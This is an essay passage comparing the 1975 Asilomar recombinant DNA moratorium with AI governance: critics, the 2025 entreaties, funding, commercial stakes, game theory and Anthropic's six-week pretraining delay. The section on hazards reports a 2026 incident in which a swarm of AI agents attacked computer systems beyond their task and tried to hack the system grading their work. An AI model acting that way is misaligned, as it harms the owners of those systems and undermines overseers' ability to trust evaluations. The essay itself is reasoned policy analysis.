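Jasanoff's essay on Asilomar is about gene editing, but its principle is general. In a 2022 talk at Harvard Kennedy School, she said that people in her field do not think it adequate to leave the governance of new technologies to scientists. She raised related concerns about AI in the Harvard Gazette podcast *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), asking who would be responsible for monitoring it and whose preferences investors would promote. She also recalled a discussion of nanotechnology in which someone asked for a single case of researchers being told to stop on bioethical grounds, and nobody could think of one. But her examples in the podcast came from nanotechnology, medicine and nuclear waste, and other scholars made the direct link from Asilomar to AI.

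One of them was Jack Stilgoe, a professor of STS at University College London. Stilgoe thought the 2017 AI conference was more inclusive than the one in 1975 but repeated some of its mistakes, and that its principles were weak, speculative and had done little to make AI more ethical. He gave credit to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton for speaking out about the dangers. "But alarm bells do not tell us what to do next," he wrote. For that, he wanted to hear from people who use AI and people whose jobs it may disrupt. (The Future of Life Institute was at least willing to listen. In November 2017, ten months after its conference, it interviewed Stilgoe for a podcast, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, which asked how the public could have a say.)

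Baltimore and Lovell-Badge view principles more favorably. In their 2025 chapter, they call principles an appropriate step for scientists who use AI in research, but say stricter governance may be necessary. After Hong Kong, Baltimore is unlikely to have expected principles to be enough.

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan make the fullest version of the charge in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They accuse the Future of Life Institute of using the Asilomar model to restrict public engagement, strengthen industry's control over AI governance and promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. Only some of these objections concern Asilomar, so they should be considered separately.

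The objection about public engagement carries over most directly. In 2017, as in 1975, the organisers chose the guests, and the guests decided on the text. Blue and Hogan list well-known critics of the industry who were absent, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Safiya Noble. They put the attendance at more than 1,000, several times the true figure, so the meeting was more exclusive than they suppose. The organisers did, however, include human-rights and civil-liberties groups, a wider range of guests than the biologists had in 1975.

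Industry control is more a new problem than one inherited from Asilomar, as Blue and Hogan say. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, whereas many of the people behind the AI principles had money in AI. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's warning that the Asilomar model would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. If the biologists of 1975 had a conflict of interest because they wanted to continue their experiments, the head of an AI company has a larger one.

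The objection to longtermism is a different kind of argument. Blue and Hogan complain that the institute dwelt on speculative future dangers and neglected harms that AI was already doing, such as discrimination, surveillance and damage to the environment. But the standard complaint about 1975 is that the scientists considered only concrete, near-term hazards they understood. An AI conference that copied the biologists in this respect would have spent its time on the harms that Blue and Hogan care about. Their objection here is to the institute's priorities, and they would presumably object to any organisation that shared them, however democratic its meetings. It is also harder to call the dangers "distant" after the warning that AI companies' own staff issued in July 2026.

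That warning came with an appeal to the US government, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the AI field is using Asilomar to avoid regulation. Berg testified against controls on research, but the 2023 pause letter invited governments to step in, which seems closer to Kennedy's position. Blue and Hogan nevertheless read the letter as assuming that the industry would stay in charge, a reading the text does not support.

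Asking for a law therefore counts strongly against the first claim, that the aim is to keep regulators away. It is weaker evidence against the other two, because people who ask for a law can still decide what the law will be about. The NIH Guidelines and the recent AI laws built on texts that the regulated parties had drafted. Legislators did pass the AI laws, whereas they passed no such law for recombinant DNA. Stilgoe's worry still applies to the AI laws, because the people who built the technology had described the problem before anyone else was asked.

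### Three hundred people and 27 entreaties

If the fault of the 1975 conference was that it included too few kinds of people, a broader meeting should do better. The organisers of The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology tried one in February 2025. More than 300 people from 25 countries attended, including biologists, regulators, entrepreneurs, social scientists, artists, members of indigenous organisations and a group of 60 younger participants. They discussed subjects that the 1975 conference had left out, including biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms. AI in biology was one of the meeting's themes. Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired that theme, told Michigan Public (2025) that he had come to believe researchers should not be the only people with a say.

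The meeting ended without a joint statement. Participants spent the next three months writing and revising shorter texts called entreaties, and the organisers published every one that at least 10% of the attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports 27 of them. An entreaty therefore needed only about 30 supporters, even if the other 270 attendees were indifferent or opposed.

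*Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, an August 2026 post by Brigitte Nerlich on the blog Making Science Public, compares the results of the two meetings using speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking. Someone who promises takes on an obligation, while someone who makes a request tries to get another person to act. On Nerlich's reading, the scientists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule, whereas the 2025 entreaties are requests. Because the people who signed them made no commitment, a regulator has nothing to ratify.

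The entreaty on AI and biotechnology, for example, proposes tiers of access to data, modelled on biosafety levels. One of the working groups behind it had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, whose developers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online. Tiered access might help prevent that, but only if somebody enforces it, and the entreaty doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

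Nerlich's contrast describes the texts fairly, but the wider guest list may not explain the difference. The biologists of 1975 had a moratorium to end and a funding agency waiting for their advice. Their successors had no moratorium to end and had to cover five large subjects instead of one. Their voting rule also mattered, because its 10% threshold let people who disagreed publish separate texts and gave them little reason to compromise. The 2017 AI conference set its threshold at 90%, which only very general principles could meet. Neither rule led to a commitment that an inspector could check.

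The public did not gain much power either. Nerlich observes that in 2025, as in 1975, the public appeared mainly as an audience or as someone to consult later, and rarely as "a co-author of what responsibility should mean". The artists and younger researchers at Asilomar in 2025 could endorse an entreaty, whereas the nun and the engineer on the Cambridge board advised a council that had the power to shut the laboratories.

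## Do the conditions that made the 1975 pause hold exist in AI?

The fullest comparison between Asilomar and AI is still Katja Grace's 2015 report. Grace had asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. The conversation yielded six features, and Grace checked whether the biologists had faced them too. If the biologists had succeeded despite them, the features would be weaker grounds for pessimism about AI. She drew on interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church, on Krimsky's history, and on participants' recorded recollections.

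| Feature that makes success look unlikely | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is new | New organisms, but fairly familiar harms and precautions | Newer, with outcomes such as government by non-humans |
| Few leading scientists are worried | Many were, and some led the response | AI researchers rarely led, and experts were divided |
| The risk is complicated to predict | Speculative, and spread over several disciplines | Neither clearly simpler nor clearly harder |
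| The remedy is useless if the risk is unreal | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | True of some work but not all |
| People cannot safely learn from mistakes | Nobody can recall an escaped organism | Similar, though hard to compare |
| People act fifteen or more years ahead | No, scientists already had the experiments planned | Yes, for the most part |

In her evidence on expert opinion, Grace mistakenly calls Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who voted against the conference statement, a Nobel laureate. A different Stanley Cohen, a biochemist at Vanderbilt University, shared the 1986 prize in medicine. The passage she cites describes only Watson and Lederberg, who also voted against the statement, as laureates. Her result does not depend on the mistake.

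AI has changed since 2015 on at least three of the six features. Expert concern has changed most. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development, now has 1,386 signatories from the leading AI companies, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The risk has also come closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) put the danger of AI agents taking over the internet six to twelve months away, whereas people in 2015 were mostly preparing for something at least fifteen years away. Researchers can also learn more from small failures, now that models misbehave in ways people can examine. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

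Grace found that the biologists differed most from the AI field in concern and timing, so the comparison is closer now than when she made it. But her six features are mostly about whether people can prepare for a danger. Whether competitors can hold back together depends more on who pays them, what they lose by waiting and whether anyone can check on them.

### The size of the field and the source of its money

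The British astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus like the one at Asilomar would be far harder to reach than in 1975, because the scientific community had grown and commercial pressure had intensified competition. Grace lists the small size of the field among the likely reasons for Asilomar's success.

The number of groups able to break a halt is only one factor, but it ought to make a halt easier to arrange in AI than it was for recombinant DNA. After Mertz and Davis found their enzyme, making recombinant DNA became easy enough, in Berg's words, for a high school science experiment, and suppliers sold everything it required. A great many laboratories could therefore have broken the moratorium. Training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies can do it.

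Funding is a bigger difference. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research funding at the time, and that two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its rules. A biologist who ignored the Guidelines risked losing nearly every source of support. This risk explains compliance with the rules after 1976 better than it explains compliance with the moratorium, which no American funder enforced. Scientists observed the moratorium anyway, according to Berg and Singer, two conference organisers who are an important source for the claim that compliance was universal.

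No public funder has that kind of power over the leading AI companies, which are funded by revenue and private investment, so a government would have to enforce a pause by law. Amodei has proposed legislation that would let the US government block both the release and the internal training of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

### Commercial stakes

Berg thought timing was decisive. In 2008 he wrote that the best response to worries about a new technology was for publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public as early as possible. He warned that once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". Corporate scientists have dominated AI research for years.

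Berg told an interviewer that the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of stock ended talk in Congress of prohibiting recombinant DNA research, because a ban suddenly looked like "shooting yourself in the foot". The dates only partly fit his account. Genentech was founded in 1976, while Congress was still interested, but it did not sell shares to the public until 1980, after the bills had failed.

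Companies' behaviour under the NIH Guidelines is evidence against Berg's pessimism. They were free to ignore the rules, and many people expected them to. Baltimore said that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee, and Berg thought companies conformed more strictly than almost any academic centre. Berg attributed this to self-interest. Companies had laboratories in the middle of towns, where neighbours would have picketed them if they had been caught evading the rules, and they could afford secure buildings.

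That is encouraging for safety rules that let the work continue. Amodei argues similarly that AI companies copy a rival's good practices when job candidates say they chose the rival because of them. The recombinant DNA case is less encouraging for a slowdown. Berg also recalled that industry scientists were well behind the academics, and that for five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology. These companies spent some money to follow the Guidelines but gave up little or no lead. An AI company that slows down may fall behind its rivals.

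### Hazards, containment and inspection

Berg's committee had a specific fear, a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, but no accident had occurred. The AI field had one in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

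AI developers have better evidence of danger now than the biologists had in 1974, but it is harder to turn into a list of experiments to avoid. The biologists could leave out certain combinations of DNA and carry on with the rest, whereas an AI developer cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a model that behaves like those agents.

Containment is also harder in AI. In 1975 biologists could keep organisms behind airlocks, and they planned to use strains that would starve outside the laboratory. Those strains were less safe than they believed. Church and his colleagues later broke open wild *E. coli* near the disabled bacteria and found that the disabled bacteria could live on the spilled contents. A stolen AI model can run outside the laboratory that trained it, for anyone who has the file of its weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough computers.

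As for compliance, the biologists had no inspectors during the moratorium and relied on knowing what other laboratories were doing. AI companies keep much of their research secret, so outsiders would need access. Two proposals would give it to them:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic has begun doing this.
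- **Audited accounts of computing power.** Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose what they use their computers for and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable. They estimate that shifting computing power to other uses, with a 15% cap, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027.

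The second proposal is closer to what the biologists had, because an auditor needs less discretion to compare a percentage with a limit than to judge whether a company has been careful enough.

The AI field also has no agreed test for when a pause should end. The test in the 1974 letter was loose (better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to contain them), but the signatories called a meeting to apply it, and everyone knew roughly when that would be. Amodei speaks of gaining "an extra year or two" for safety research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Such a large difference over the length of a pause probably reflects disagreement about its purpose.

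### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a simple model, two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and higher numbers are better for them. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. B faces the same choice. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. Promises do not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by breaking its promise, but a large enough penalty for racing would.

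Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough for the racer that it scores only 2 instead of 4. A now does best to slow down if B does, since 3 is more than 2, but still does best to race if B races. Each company will therefore slow down if it is confident that the other will. Fountain's summary on NPR in October, that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does, describes this version. Here trustworthy inspection might be enough, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the companies also need someone to punish cheating.

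The biologists of 1974 were probably in an easier position than AI developers are now. A laboratory that waited lost some months, and one that cheated would have had to publish its results to disapproving colleagues. AI executives talk as if they were in the same position, with higher stakes. Many policymakers assume that the United States or China would gain most by pressing ahead while the other paused. Abiri disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that a lead in AI does not last long enough to be worth the danger. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If governments believed him, an agreement would be easier to reach, but it might still be very hard. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be harder than negotiating the nuclear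 treaties of the Cold War.

Asilomar is not a useful precedent for dealing with rival states. The organisers excluded biological weapons partly because, Berg recalled, they did not think scientists could usefully say much about what the Russians might be doing. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that recombinant DNA techniques had been used to engineer such weapons despite the restraint of academic biologists.

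AI companies also face a legal obstacle that the biologists did not. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage a joint announcement like the one Berg's committee made.

### A delay of six weeks

One company has since slowed down a little on its own. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that developers needed to slow down enough to steer safely. He said that the delay was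 not prompted by an incident and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland was less impressed. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

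Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These are forecasts from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

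The delay does show that a company can give up some time without a guarantee from its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. But a few weeks is a small test of restraint compared with the moratorium, which lasted seven months before the biologists met to discuss ending it. Anthropic will also decide for itself when to resume. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

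A single defector can also undo everyone else's restraint, as He Jiankui did with the gene-edited twins born in 2018. No funder or inspector enforced the 2015 summit's statement against such work, and one small team could do it in secret. A Chinese court sent He to prison in 2019, after the children had been born. A very large AI training run would be harder to hide than He's experiment was, which is one reason proposals for checking compliance focus on computing power.

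### What the safety record cannot prove

Grace judged that Asilomar achieved its immediate aims, but she could not say it had averted a disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent.

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. That record does not prove that the Asilomar model works, because if the organisms were harmless, it would have been just as clean without the containment measures. It also stayed clean after the NIH relaxed most of its rules, as one would expect if there had been little to contain. Berg himself used the record to show that the colleagues who had seen no risk were right, and he told Grace that he could not say the Guidelines had saved lives.

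The safeguards may still have been good. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat against a real hazard, and experienced microbiologists had been horrified to see biochemists pour cultures down the drain. But how much the safeguards would have helped depends on the hazard. Grace gives the example of organisms that escape about once a month, and strict procedures that halve the chance. The procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation.
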